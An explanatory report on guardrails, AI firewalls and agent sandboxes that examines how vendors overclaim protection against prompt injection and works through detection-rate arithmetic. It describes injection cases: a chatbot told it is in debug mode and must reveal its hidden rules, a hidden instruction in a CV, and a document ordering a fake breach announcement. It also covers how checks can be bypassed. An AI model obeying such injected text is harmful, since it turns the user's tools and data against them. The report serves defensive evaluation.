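# Overclaiming and honest scoping in commercial AI agent safety products

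## What guardrails, AI firewalls and agent sandboxes do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses actions as well as words. It reads messages, opens web pages, runs commands and calls tools, which are functions in other software, such as a customer database lookup. It usually has access to someone's files, passwords and money. Vendors sell products meant to keep attackers from hijacking agents and to keep agents from leaking data or doing damage.

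A guardrail is software that inspects the text going into or coming out of an AI model and blocks or flags what it classifies as unsafe. An AI firewall is a guardrail sold as a separate checkpoint for all traffic to and from a model. An agent sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and credentials (passwords and access keys) an agent can reach.

Cloud providers sell guardrails alongside the models they host, including Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Google's Model Armor and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. Network security companies such as Cloudflare, Akamai, Fortinet and F5 have added AI firewalls to their older products. Lasso Security and NeuralTrust are specialist firms. AI labs build protection into their own agents, and Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, come with sandboxes. The directory page *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*,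 from Agent Security Index, listed 17 filtering products on 20 November 2026, five of which are open source or have an open-source edition. One of the 17, LLM Guard, has had no maintainer since July 2026. Bigger companies have been buying the specialists. Lakera Guard is now Check Point AI Guardrails, and F5 bought CalypsoAI and renamed its product, so buyers can easily find old test results under a name the product no longer uses.

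### One task, followed through

Suppose a purchasing employee tells an agent to answer a supplier's question about a delivery date. The agent reads the supplier's email, opens the supplier's web page to check a part number, calls a tool to look up the order, and sends a reply.

Microsoft documents four checkpoints for guardrails in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications: the user's input, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output to the user. The employee's instruction is user input. The email and the web page are tool responses, because they reach the agent through tools. The order lookup is a tool call followed by a tool response. The reply to the supplier is also a tool call, because the agent sends it through a mail tool. The output checkpoint inspects the message the employee gets at the end, such as "Done, I've answered them."

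So a guardrail that covers only input and output, which is enough for a plain chatbot, would inspect only the employee's request and the closing line. Foundry's two tool checkpoints are still in preview and scan nothing unless the customer configures them. An agent's guardrail also fully replaces the one on its underlying model, so a strict guardrail on the model gives no protection if the agent's is lax. Microsoft has since published a finer scheme, the Agent Control Specification, with eight points from startup to shutdown at which a policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate.

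An AI firewall often sits further out. Akamai's *Firewall for AI* can inspect prompts and responses at the network's edge, on servers between the users and the application. The detection fields in Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* describe the prompt in the incoming request. A firewall placed there would inspect the employee's instruction, but it would inspect the supplier's web page only if the company had also routed the agent's browsing through it. Even if an AI firewall is designed to inspect "all traffic", its actual coverage depends on what the company routes through it.

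A control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it sits, as Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) explain in *guardscope*, a framework for measuring what such controls check. They also describe a trade-off between detail and coverage. A gateway in front of an agent's tools receives the full detail of each request, but only for requests that go through it. Monitoring in the kernel, the core of the operating system, records nearly every action, but without the content.

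The sandbox encloses the agent or the commands it runs. If the agent runs a command that tries to open the payroll folder, the operating system checks the folder against a list and refuses access. The check doesn't depend on what the supplier's email says. If the reply quotes a confidential price, the sandbox lets it through, because the agent has permission to use the mail server.

### Prompt injection

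Most of these products address prompt injection, an attack in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the example of someone telling a chatbot that it is in debug mode and must reveal its hidden rules. In indirect injection, the text arrives in content the agent reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a candidate who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. Microsoft's example is a document containing an order to announce a security breach on the company blog.

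In the purchasing example, an attacker who can change the supplier's web page can put text in front of the agent, even though the employee is honest and the supplier may be too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) attributes this weakness to applications combining a developer's instructions and third-party data in one natural-language context, with no reliable way to separate them.

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and developers largely solved it. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database can never interpret the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Instructions, emails and web pages all become one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the model predicts the next token from everything so far.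 *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers of the model process all of these inputs, with no hard boundary inside. For this reason, David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way developers fixed SQL injection.

Developers can make prompt injection harder by putting markers around untrusted text, labeling who is speaking, or training the model to rank instructions by source. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates markers and labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. Part of the reason may be that models infer who is speaking from how the text sounds, even when the text is labeled otherwise, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found. Training helps more, though unevenly. A research review by the software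 company Red Hat, *Beyond guardrails* (2026), puts the success rate of one such method at about 95% on the best test and as low as 72% on others. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists separating instructions from data, "if attainable", as an open problem and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics.

### How a guardrail decides

Most guardrails contain a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, here roughly "attack" and "harmless". The decision takes four steps:

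1. Text arrives at a checkpoint.
2. The classifier gives it a score.
3. The guardrail compares the score with a threshold.
4. The result triggers an action, such as blocking the text or writing a log entry.

Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a guardrail that scores text from 1 to 99, with lower scores indicating greater danger. Text scoring below 20 strongly resembles known injections, text scoring from 20 to 49 has some of their features, and text scoring 50 or more looks normal. The customer chooses the score below which the guardrail blocks messages. A message scoring 25 would get through at a threshold of 20 but not at 30. A threshold of 50 would also block a message scoring 45, which might be an attack or a request for a short story, Cloudflare's own example of harmless text that can look like an injection.

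The detection rate is the share of attacks that a product catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly blocks or flags. A stricter threshold tends to raise both, so the product misses fewer attacks but wrongly blocks or flags more harmless inputs. The effect on a day's real traffic has to be calculated.

Vendors set or recommend different starting sensitivities. Coralogix, a monitoring company, scores from 0 to 1 and by default blocks anything at 0.7 or above. Check Point's *Policies* defines four levels, from L1, which has hardly any false positives, to L4, the default, which it calls "paranoid". Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* advises customers to start prompt-injection detection at one of the two less sensitive settings out of three. Two products that both "block prompt injection" may therefore behave quite differently when first installed,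 even if their classifiers are equally good.

A guardrail's response to a violation matters as much as its detection accuracy. In "inspect only" mode, Google's Model Armor logs a violation and lets the text continue. Even in "inspect and block" mode, it returns a verdict and the service that called it has to do the blocking. In Check Point's Detect mode, the main field in the response reads "not flagged" whatever the detectors found, so that customers can monitor performance without interrupting users. These features are sensible for a trial period, but they mean that a company can have a guardrail with an excellent detection rate that doesn't block any violations.

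*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. An agent may read an injected instruction and ignore it. A classifier can therefore correctly detect injected text without showing whether the attacker controlled the agent.

Red Hat also points out that a guardrail has to be quick, so it usually runs on a smaller, less capable model than the one it protects and can miss things the larger model understands. A guardrail as capable as the main model would slow down every request and cost more. Red Hat compares guardrails to the web application firewalls that companies put in front of ordinary websites. They provide a safety net against known attacks, which is useful where the application has holes, but they don't replace a secure application. That description of their role seems about right, though tests are still needed to show how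 well they perform it.

### How a sandbox enforces a boundary

A boundary is a limit that the operating system, network or hardware enforces, whatever the model outputs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists the usual ones for agents: a restricted view of the file system, limited network access, and no credentials unless they are explicitly granted.

To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request to the operating system. The sandbox supplies rules about which requests to grant, and the operating system checks the file path or address against them. It doesn't score requests, and it refuses a forbidden one whether the agent is working for its user or for an attacker.

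Codex is a typical case. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that run on the user's own machine have no network access by default and can write only to the active workspace. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* states that Claude Code's sandbox also blocks changes to files outside the current working directory, including changes made by any script or program that a command starts.

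A sandbox often covers only part of the product. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code states that its sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, which are text instructions the agent gives to the operating system. The agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox, under separate permission rules. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can read any key inside its environment, and recommends keeping third-party credentials outside that environment.

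### "Catches most" and "cannot reach"

A vendor can support the claim that a classifier catches most attacks by testing it and reporting how many of the test attacks it caught, at what threshold, and how many harmless messages it blocked. The result describes only the attacks in the test, and the next attacker will write something else. More testing can make the figure more precise, but it can't show that the classifier catches all attacks, because an attack can be rephrased in endless ways. David C therefore advises buyers to beware of any product whose vendor claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and to look for vendors who understand how they reduce it.

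A boundary supports a "cannot reach" claim, for example that commands from this agent cannot write outside this folder. The evidence is the rule, the mechanism that enforces it, and a check that the mechanism was running. The claim extends to attacks that nobody has written yet, because the boundary does not depend on how an attack is worded. It does not cover actions inside the boundary, where a hijacked agent can still delete files it is allowed to edit or write to people it is allowed to email. Unlike a claim to catch most attacks, a "cannot reach" claim is false if even one route is open, and sandboxes do have flaws and bad settings.

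A single product can combine the two. By default, when a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside. Depending on the mode, a person, a standing rule or a classifier approves the retry. If a classifier approves it, the claim that holds for that command weakens from "cannot reach" to "catches most". Anthropic lets users and administrators turn these retries off, which a buyer who wants the stronger claim needs to know.

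### What counts as an overclaim

An overclaim is a statement about a product that is stronger or broader than the evidence for it. For example, "stops prompt injection" is too strong if the product caught most attacks in a test, and "protects your agents" is too broad if the test covered only chat messages. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, describe over-claiming as treating bounded evidence as a guarantee about deployment. Their sandboxes are test environments, unlike the products above, but their remedy applies to those products too. A claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs.

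Akamai, for example, writes on its product page that organizations can deploy chatbots at scale "without the fear of security breaches". The page describes a product that inspects prompts and responses, but gives no detection rate. Such inspection could support a claim about detecting a share of attacks, but not a claim that organizations need not fear breaches.

A vendor with careful wording and good evidence can still ship a software bug, where the product fails to do what its makers designed it to do and a code change fixes it. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could override a user's decision to forbid retries outside the sandbox. This looks like a bug, though Anthropic doesn't call it one, and whether it was one depends on what the setting was supposed to guarantee.

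Some claims were true when made but are now out of date. Codex's sandbox supported WSL1, an older system for running Linux programs on Windows, through version 0.114. OpenAI dropped that support in 0.115, so a security review that correctly listed it for 0.114 was out of date after the next update.

A statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. A salesperson who tells a customer that an outside laboratory has tested the product, knowing that none has, is lying. Outsiders can seldom show what a vendor knew. Motive is just as hard to establish, so accusations of safety-washing (presenting a product or company as safer than it is to win trust, sales or lighter regulation) are also hard to prove. An overclaim is easier to establish because a buyer needs only the claim and the evidence. The categories can also blur over time, since a vendor who learns that a claim is out of date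 but leaves it on the website is overclaiming from then on.

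## Reading what vendors say their products prevent

Vendors usually describe a guardrail twice, on a product page for buyers and in technical documentation for the engineers who install it. On the product page they tend to say that it blocks and prevents attacks, but in the documentation they more often say that it detects and flags them, which means the customer's own software has to do the blocking.

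### Product pages beside documentation

On 26 November 2026, Akamai's product page for Firewall for AI said the product would detect and block prompt injections before they reach the model. *Protect your AI apps*, the public part of Akamai's documentation, opens with detecting problems in prompts and flagging them in responses, and mentions blocking only further down. It also says that Akamai offers the firewall "in limited availability". Akamai's product brief from March 2025 lists three things the firewall can do about a threat, depending partly on the customer's appetite for risk: log it, alter the model's response, or deny the request. The firewall therefore blocks a prompt injection only when it is set to deny the request. *Akamai Firewall for AI Policy*, a guide from Zuplo, whose gateway connects to the firewall, explains that a rule in Monitor mode produces a log entry and by default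 lets the request through.

The gap between sales page and manual is wider at Check Point. On 4 December 2026, *AI Security Solutions*, the sales page for a range that includes the former Lakera Guard, invited companies to embrace AI "Fully Protected" and promised to "keep agents from taking unsafe actions". *Prompt Defense*, a page in the manual, describes a guardrail that detects attacks so that the customer's application can block them, warn the user or alert security staff. According to *Introduction to AI Agent Security*, the guardrail screens text, audio screening is in early access, and defense against attacks in images is "coming soon". A company whose agent reads screenshots or scanned invoices is therefore not fully protected at any setting.

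Microsoft has put the promise and the caveat in one document. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* begins with a service that "detects and blocks" attacks and ends with a troubleshooting note that it may miss some attacks and flag some legitimate prompts, so customers should always add other checks. In between, Microsoft describes a content platform that uses the service and thereby "ensures all AI-generated content is safe, ethical, and compliant with community guidelines". Prompt Shields inspects prompts and documents before the model answers. It can't ensure anything about all the answers, because a model can give a false or offensive answer to an ordinary question. Documentation is not always the sober version, then. Still, the boldest wording comes from a promotional post about the insurer AXA, in which Microsoft presents Prompt Shields as a way "to prevent any jailbreaking of the model". (A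 jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training.)

Agent Security Index, which checks its entries against vendors' sites or other public sources, uses milder verbs in its summaries of Amazon's, Google's and Cloudflare's products. These verbs fit how the products work. For example, AWS's *GuardrailChecksPromptAttackResultEntry*, a reference page for programmers, describes a check that returns separate severity scores for jailbreak, prompt injection and prompt leakage. The scores don't block anything unless someone decides how to act on them.

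The table shows the two kinds of wording side by side, with the dates when the wording was live. Microsoft's wording for buyers comes from its catalogue entry *Azure AI Content Safety*.

| Product | Wording for buyers | Technical documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Akamai Firewall for AI | "Detects and blocks prompt injection" (26 Nov 2026) | Detects and flags; the customer chooses whether to log, modify or deny |
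| Check Point AI Guardrails, formerly Lakera Guard | "Block prompt injection" (4 Dec 2026) | Detects; flags only in Enforce mode; covers text, with audio in early access (24 Nov 2026) |
| Azure Prompt Shields | "Detect and block prompt injection attacks" | "May not catch all attack vectors"; Microsoft trained and tested it in eight languages |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | "Prompt-attack detection" (Agent Security Index, 20 Nov 2026) | Returns a severity score from 0 to 1 |
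| Google Model Armor | "Screens" prompts, responses and agent interactions (Agent Security Index, 20 Nov 2026) | Logs a violation or returns a verdict; the calling service does the blocking |
| Cloudflare AI Security for Apps | "Flags" prompt injection (Agent Security Index, 20 Nov 2026) | Scores text from 1 to 99; the customer sets the threshold |

The product pages are accurate in the sense that the products can block attacks. But a buyer who reads "blocks" can't tell how many attacks get through or whether someone has to turn the blocking on.

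### Splitting a claim into six parts

Before checking a claim, a buyer needs to know what the vendor is claiming. Six questions bring that out:

1. Which harm does the product prevent? An injected instruction, a data leak and a forbidden payment are different harms.
2. Which attacker does the vendor have in mind, someone pasting a known attack or someone who watches the response and tries again?
3. Which inputs does the claim cover? They might be user messages, web pages, tool responses or images, in one language or a hundred.
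4. Which configuration does it assume, including version, sensitivity, mode and price plan? Cloudflare, for instance, sells its detection fields only as a paid add-on for enterprise customers.
5. Which measure does the vendor use, such as a detection rate or a false positive rate?
6. Which evidence supports it? A full answer names the test, who ran it and when.

The buyer then marks each part as present, partial or missing. Mindgard's *Who Guards the Guardrails?* recommends similar questions and adds one about how testing will continue after the product is installed. Mindgard sells such testing, so it benefits when buyers ask these questions, but they are still good questions.

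A sentence from a press release shows how the procedure works. Check Point (2025) announced its purchase of Lakera on 16 September and wrote that Lakera's platform "delivers detection rates above 98 percent", with a delay under 50 milliseconds and false positives below 0.5%. In the same sentence, it claimed that this lets enterprises protect "AI-driven workloads" without reducing speed or accuracy.

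The claim only partly specifies the harm. The sentence doesn't name what the platform detects, but a neighboring sentence lists prompt injection, data leakage and model manipulation. These call for quite different tests, and a single rate can hardly describe all three.

Check Point doesn't describe the attackers in the test. It says the platform learns from more than 80 million attack patterns from Gandalf, Lakera's online game in which players try to outwit an AI system, but those patterns don't show whether the attackers in the test could see a refusal and try something else.

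Check Point describes the inputs only partially at best, since "AI-driven workloads" could mean almost anything. Elsewhere in the release it mentions agents, "multimodal workflows" and more than 100 languages, but it doesn't connect any of them to the 98%.

The sentence also omits the configuration, which is a serious gap. A vendor could measure its detection rate at the strictest of the guardrail's four sensitivity levels and its false positive rate at the most lenient. Both figures would be accurate, but no customer could get both at once. Nothing suggests that Check Point did this, but the sentence doesn't rule it out. Lakera advises buyers in its evaluation guide to start with a lenient level and not to evaluate with the strict default.

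The claim includes a detection rate and a false positive rate, both of which are defined terms. But "below 0.5 percent" is a loose limit for false positives, since the evaluation guide gives about 0.1% as a typical result for a successful trial. On Amazon's marketplace, Check Point charges $74,000 a year for 10 million requests. If nearly all of those are harmless, a rate of 0.1% means about 10,000 wrong flags a year, and 0.5% means about 50,000.

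Check Point doesn't name the test behind the 98%. The most likely source is the Prompt Injection Test (PINT), which Lakera built itself. Lakera describes it as 3,007 English inputs, including attacks, harmless inputs meant to trigger false alarms, and inputs that test the handling of large documents. In the test's results table, Lakera lists a score of 98.0964% for Lakera Guard, dated 12 June 2024. If the 98% came from this test, it was 15 months old at the time of the announcement and covered only one of the hundred languages. It probably also wasn't a detection rate, because passing harmless inputs seems to count toward the score. For example, on a test with 300 attacks and 700 harmless messages, a product that catches 285 attacks and passes 695 harmless messages scores 98% (980 of 1,000 correct), but its detection rate is 95%.

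So the sentence has one part present, two partial and three missing. ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* still repeated the number, reporting that the product "has been shown to deliver" detection rates above 98%, where Check Point had written only "delivers". A buyer who read the trade press first would think that someone had demonstrated the figure.

### Where the wording outruns the evidence

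Absolute verbs are the easiest overclaims to spot. When a vendor says its product "blocks", "prevents" or "stops" attacks without giving a rate, many readers will assume 100%. "Any" and "fully" are worse because they leave no room for a modest reading. Sometimes the context shows that an absolute phrase has a narrower meaning. In Check Point's documentation, "will always detect attacks" appears in a sentence about modes, and means that the detectors keep running when the guardrail isn't flagging anything.

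A percentage isn't much more informative than a verb like "prevents" unless the vendor names the test behind it. In May 2026, Lakera's *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications* gave a PINT score of 97.7%, which a buyer can at least look up, and a false positive rate of 0.16%, with no test named. Lakera also called the product the world's most advanced prompt defense, and supported this partly by reporting that customers "consistently tell us" so.

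Renaming can also attach a result to a different product, sometimes unintentionally. ITPro's report called Lakera's products Lakera Red and Lakera Guard. The copy of the press release now on Check Point's site calls them Check Point AI Red Teaming and Check Point AI Agent Security, so the 98% figure now appears to describe AI Agent Security. But Check Point's *AI Agent Security Early Access* (2026) introduces AI Agent Security as a new product with agent discovery, risk ratings and a new runtime defense, Agent Behavior Defense, none of which the 2025 figure could have covered. The renaming was probably routine, and Microsoft has renamed a product too. According to a notice on its *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* (2025), Azure AI Content Safety is now Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane.

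A product can also change while keeping the same name. Check Point updates the underlying models of its cloud service daily and those of its self-hosted version roughly every two weeks, so a score from June 2024 describes neither current version. The PINT results table lists a June 2024 test of Lakera Guard and a February 2025 test of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. A buyer who ranks the products by that table is comparing versions tested almost eight months apart.

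Claims about agents deserve particular suspicion when the evidence comes from chat. Check Point's guardrail screens tool responses and tool descriptions, so its claim to cover agents has some basis, but the company discloses in its documentation that it has optimized the detectors for "conversational AI use cases". In a test like PINT, a product classifies pieces of text and no agent acts on them, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the product can keep agents from taking unsafe actions. Images are a clearer case, because the 2025 press release promised protection for multimodal workflows (ones that combine text with images or sound), and 14 months later the defense for images was still to come.

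Some vendors claim to prevent harms that their products are poorly suited to prevent. In its 2025 brief, Akamai promised protection from data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, and from backdoors, which are hidden behaviors an attacker plants in the model. A firewall that reads prompts and responses might catch some of the resulting bad answers, but by then the attacker has already altered the model. Readers can spot this problem without testing the product by asking which harm it is supposed to prevent and which inputs it reads.

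### Limits in the vendors' own words

The same vendors can also be candid. Check Point's documentation has a section headed "Out of scope" with examples of prompts that the guardrail will let through, such as "Give me the secret." Check Point reasons that this request does harm only if someone has given the model a secret, which nobody should do, and that companies should protect sensitive data by traditional means outside the model. This is a good example of honest scoping because it tells the buyer what the product will miss, why, and what to do about it. Lakera's *AI Agent Security Overview* also calls the product "one layer" and points to identity, cloud and network controls for other parts of the job.

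Microsoft names the eight languages in which it trained and tested Prompt Shields and cautions that quality may vary in others. On the Azure product page, it tells customers to do their own testing in all cases. Other limits are harder to find. TrueFoundry, whose gateway can call the service, says that each request can contain at most 10,000 characters and that longer prompts fail unless they are split first. A company that wants to screen long contracts needs to know this before it buys.

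Lakera has itself argued against trusting scores like its own. In its announcement for the webinar *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, the company said that developers had tuned their products to every public test until the results meant little, and that 99% accuracy on a public set of injections "does not translate into being an effective defense in practice". Lakera offered PINT as the remedy, with a way to refresh the inputs if developers tuned their products to it too. The same argument applies to PINT once vendors start advertising their PINT scores.

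When a vendor's documentation is more candid than its product page, a buyer can treat the documentation as the real claim and ask the salesperson to confirm in writing anything on the product page that goes beyond it.

### Could an absolute claim be true?

Some absolute claims can be true. Check Point's guardrail lets a customer list the tools that an agent may call. The claim "This agent cannot call a tool that is not on the list" could hold without exception, provided every call goes through the check and the application enforces the result, because the check only compares a name with a list and doesn't have to judge intent. A guardrail that blocked every message would also stop every prompt injection, but it would be unusable. Vendors sell software that is meant to let useful text through and stop hostile text, and absolute claims about that software are doubtful.

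In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016), a researcher at Microsoft, worked out which security claims evidence can refute. The paper starts from the fact that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation shows it is secure, because someone may break in tomorrow.

A vendor might claim that its product is sufficient for security, meaning that no system using it will ever suffer a bad outcome. One successful attack on a system with the product refutes this. A vendor might instead claim that the product is necessary, meaning that every system without it will eventually suffer a bad outcome. To refute that, someone would have to show that a system without the product will stay safe forever. Nobody can observe this, so no evidence can count against the claim.

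"Blocks prompt injection" does better on this test than its reputation suggests, because it is roughly a claim of sufficiency, and a single bypass refutes it. Check Point's sales page also includes the sentence "You need guardrails where AI runs", which is a claim of necessity. That may be good advice, but a company running agents for years without a guardrail or an incident wouldn't refute it, because a salesperson could always reply that the company had been lucky. Similarly, Herley reports using a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident, which doesn't refute the usual advice about passwords.

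A claim that a product "improves security" sounds more modest, but Herley shows that it can be just as hard to refute. Suppose companies with the product suffer as many incidents as companies without it. The vendor has three good replies:

- The product may be a backup. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks.
- Attackers may have found a cheaper way in for now.
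- The attack may be too rare for the comparison to detect a difference. If it hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to watch millions of users for several years.

Herley proposes that whoever makes the claim should name the conditions under which the product would make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and no difference appears, the claim is false. The conditions have to be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because the vendor can always answer that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

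Without such conditions, security teams have a reason to add a product after each new attack but never a reason to remove one. A team with a fixed budget therefore cannot rank the products it already pays for.

Vague terms can make even a sufficiency claim hard to refute. After a bypass, a vendor can reply that the attack wasn't really prompt injection, or that the customer had chosen the wrong mode. Answering the six questions before the purchase rules out most of these replies. For example, Check Point's out-of-scope list includes "Give me the secret", so everyone knows in advance that it doesn't count as a failure if that prompt gets through. When a bypass does count, the vendor should revise the claim as well as the software. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues more generally that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do.

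### The NIST theorem

Herley's argument leaves open whether some guardrail could stop every attack. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out to prove that none can. The final version appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

The proof adapts a famous theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, in a form due to Gregory Chaitin. Gödel showed that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev treats guardrails as a checker, a procedure that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument then runs as follows:

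1. Pick a large number *n*. Only finitely many computer programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts, no program that short can print them.
2. Suppose the checker could verify this fact for even one such prompt. Then someone could write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a pair, and prints that prompt.
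3. This search program consists of a fixed part plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For *n* = 1,000,000 that is 20 bits. For large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
4. So a short program has printed a prompt that no short program can print. This is a contradiction, and the checker can therefore never verify the fact, although it is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

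NIST said in its 9 June 2026 news release announcing the result that some prompt will always get an AI system to disregard its rules, and that the only difficulty is finding it.

The announcement goes further than the theorem. The fact that the checker can't verify concerns the length of the shortest program that can print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing anything about such programs. The theorem is also true of a guardrail that blocks everything and so lets no attack through. The announcement also needs Vassilev's other argument, which is that words are ambiguous, people can disguise a request in endless ways, and any set of rules is finite. That argument is convincing and agrees with the experience of people who attack these systems, but it isn't a mathematical proof.

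Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. Vassilev also points out that the limits are now so large that nobody has the resources to test every prompt that fits. This practical point is probably more useful to a buyer than the theorem itself.

Even on the agency's reading, the result has no bearing on which product to buy. The proof gives no method of attack, no failure rate and no estimate of the resources an attack would take. By its standard, a guardrail that misses one attack in ten and one that misses one in ten thousand are equally imperfect. The result also doesn't undermine boundaries that work without judging prompts, such as operating system permissions that block access to the payroll folder.

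Vassilev recommends continually searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails, and planning to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have. A vendor could make a claim worth checking about this by reporting how long skilled testers took to get past the guardrails.

### "Stop" and "reduce"

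Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar position without relying on a theorem. David C, who warned about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, tells security teams that prompt injection will remain a "residual risk" that no product or appliance can fully remove. The reasoning draws on an old idea in computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its privileges by someone who has fewer. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and so recommends designing each system on the assumption that the trick will sometimes work.

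A company should assume that an attacker who controls what the agent reads can use every tool the agent has. One remedy is to lower the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. While the purchasing agent reads a stranger's email, it should be able to do only what the company would let that stranger do. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C concludes that a language model may be the wrong tool for the job, which a guardrail vendor is unlikely to suggest.

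David C's preference for vendors who talk of reducing the risk is sound, since the claim that a product "stops prompt injection" is almost certainly false and one bypass will disprove it. The claim that a product "reduces the risk of prompt injection" is probably true of most of these products, but Herley's argument still applies because the claim is so vague that nothing could disprove it. A vendor could therefore switch to the weaker claim without giving the buyer any more information.

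A vendor that says its product reduces attacks, rather than prevents them, needs to state by how much and under what conditions. Such a claim might read, with invented figures: "We tested version 4.2 at its second sensitivity level on a purchasing agent with three tools. Attackers who could see each response and try 100 times took control in 6% of attempts, compared with 30% without the guardrail." A buyer could repeat that test to check whether the claim is true.

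## What a detection rate does and does not show

A product with "99% detection" can be very good or nearly useless. A buyer can often work out which with a few lines of arithmetic if the vendor discloses the other numbers needed.

### Four outcomes

When a guardrail checks an input, it can flag an attack (a true positive), miss an attack (a false negative), flag a harmless input (a false positive) or pass a harmless input (a true negative). In the earlier example of a test with 300 attacks and 700 harmless messages, the product had 285 true positives, 15 false negatives, 5 false positives and 695 true negatives.

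| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, or recall | Share of attacks that the product catches | 285 / 300 | 95% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless inputs that it flags | 5 / 700 | 0.7% |
| Precision | Share of its flags that are real attacks | 285 / 290 | 98.3% |
| F1 | Detection rate and precision combined | 2 × 0.95 × 0.983 / (0.95 + 0.983) | 96.6% |

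The miss rate is 100% minus the detection rate, so here it is 5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks), and it stays close to the lower of the two. A product that catches 10% of attacks and never raises a false alarm has an F1 of 18%, whereas an ordinary average would be 55%.

### Moving the threshold

As with Check Point's 98%, a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

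Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, measured how much detection a looser or stricter threshold buys. They trained detectors on public collections of harmful and harmless prompts. Then they recorded how many harmful prompts each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1%, 5% or 10% of the harmless ones. These are the results for a detector built on RoBERTa, a small language model:

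| Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught, same sources as the training data | Harmful prompts caught, new sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 44% |
| 5% | 96% | 58% |
| 10% | 98% | 63% |

On familiar prompts, accepting 5% false positives instead of 1% looks like a bargain. On new prompts, the same concession gains only about a third as much. (The familiar test had just 40 harmless prompts, so one false alarm already amounts to 2.5% and the 55% is a rough figure.)

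F1 can hide this trade-off. On the new prompts, Akinrele and Gowda found two detectors with almost the same F1 (75.3% and 75.0%), averaged over harmful and harmless prompts. At a 1% false positive rate, the first caught 34% of harmful prompts and the second caught 46%. A buyer who can tolerate few false alarms and who chose by F1 would have picked the worse detector for their needs.

### A million inputs, ten attacks

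Suppose a company's agents read a million inputs a day, ten of which are malicious. Their guardrail has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%.

1. It catches 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 attacks a day, or about ten.
2. It misses 0.1 attacks a day, or one every ten days.
3. It wrongly flags 999,990 × 0.01, or about 10,000 harmless inputs a day.
4. Its precision is 9.9 / (9.9 + 10,000), or about 0.1%.

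So only one alarm in a thousand is real, and the product's F1 in the company's traffic is 0.2%. If a tester had used equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, the same product's precision and F1 would both have been 99%. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of inputs that are attacks. A vendor that advertises precision or F1 therefore needs to state the mix of inputs in the test.

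Most people ignore the base rate when they judge detection rates. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the classic treatment for computer security, starts with a medical example. A test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

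Axelsson then worked through the example of a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 0.001% for 66% of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that false positive rate, the share falls to 58%. When attacks are this rare, precision depends far more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate, although vendors usually put the detection rate in the headline.

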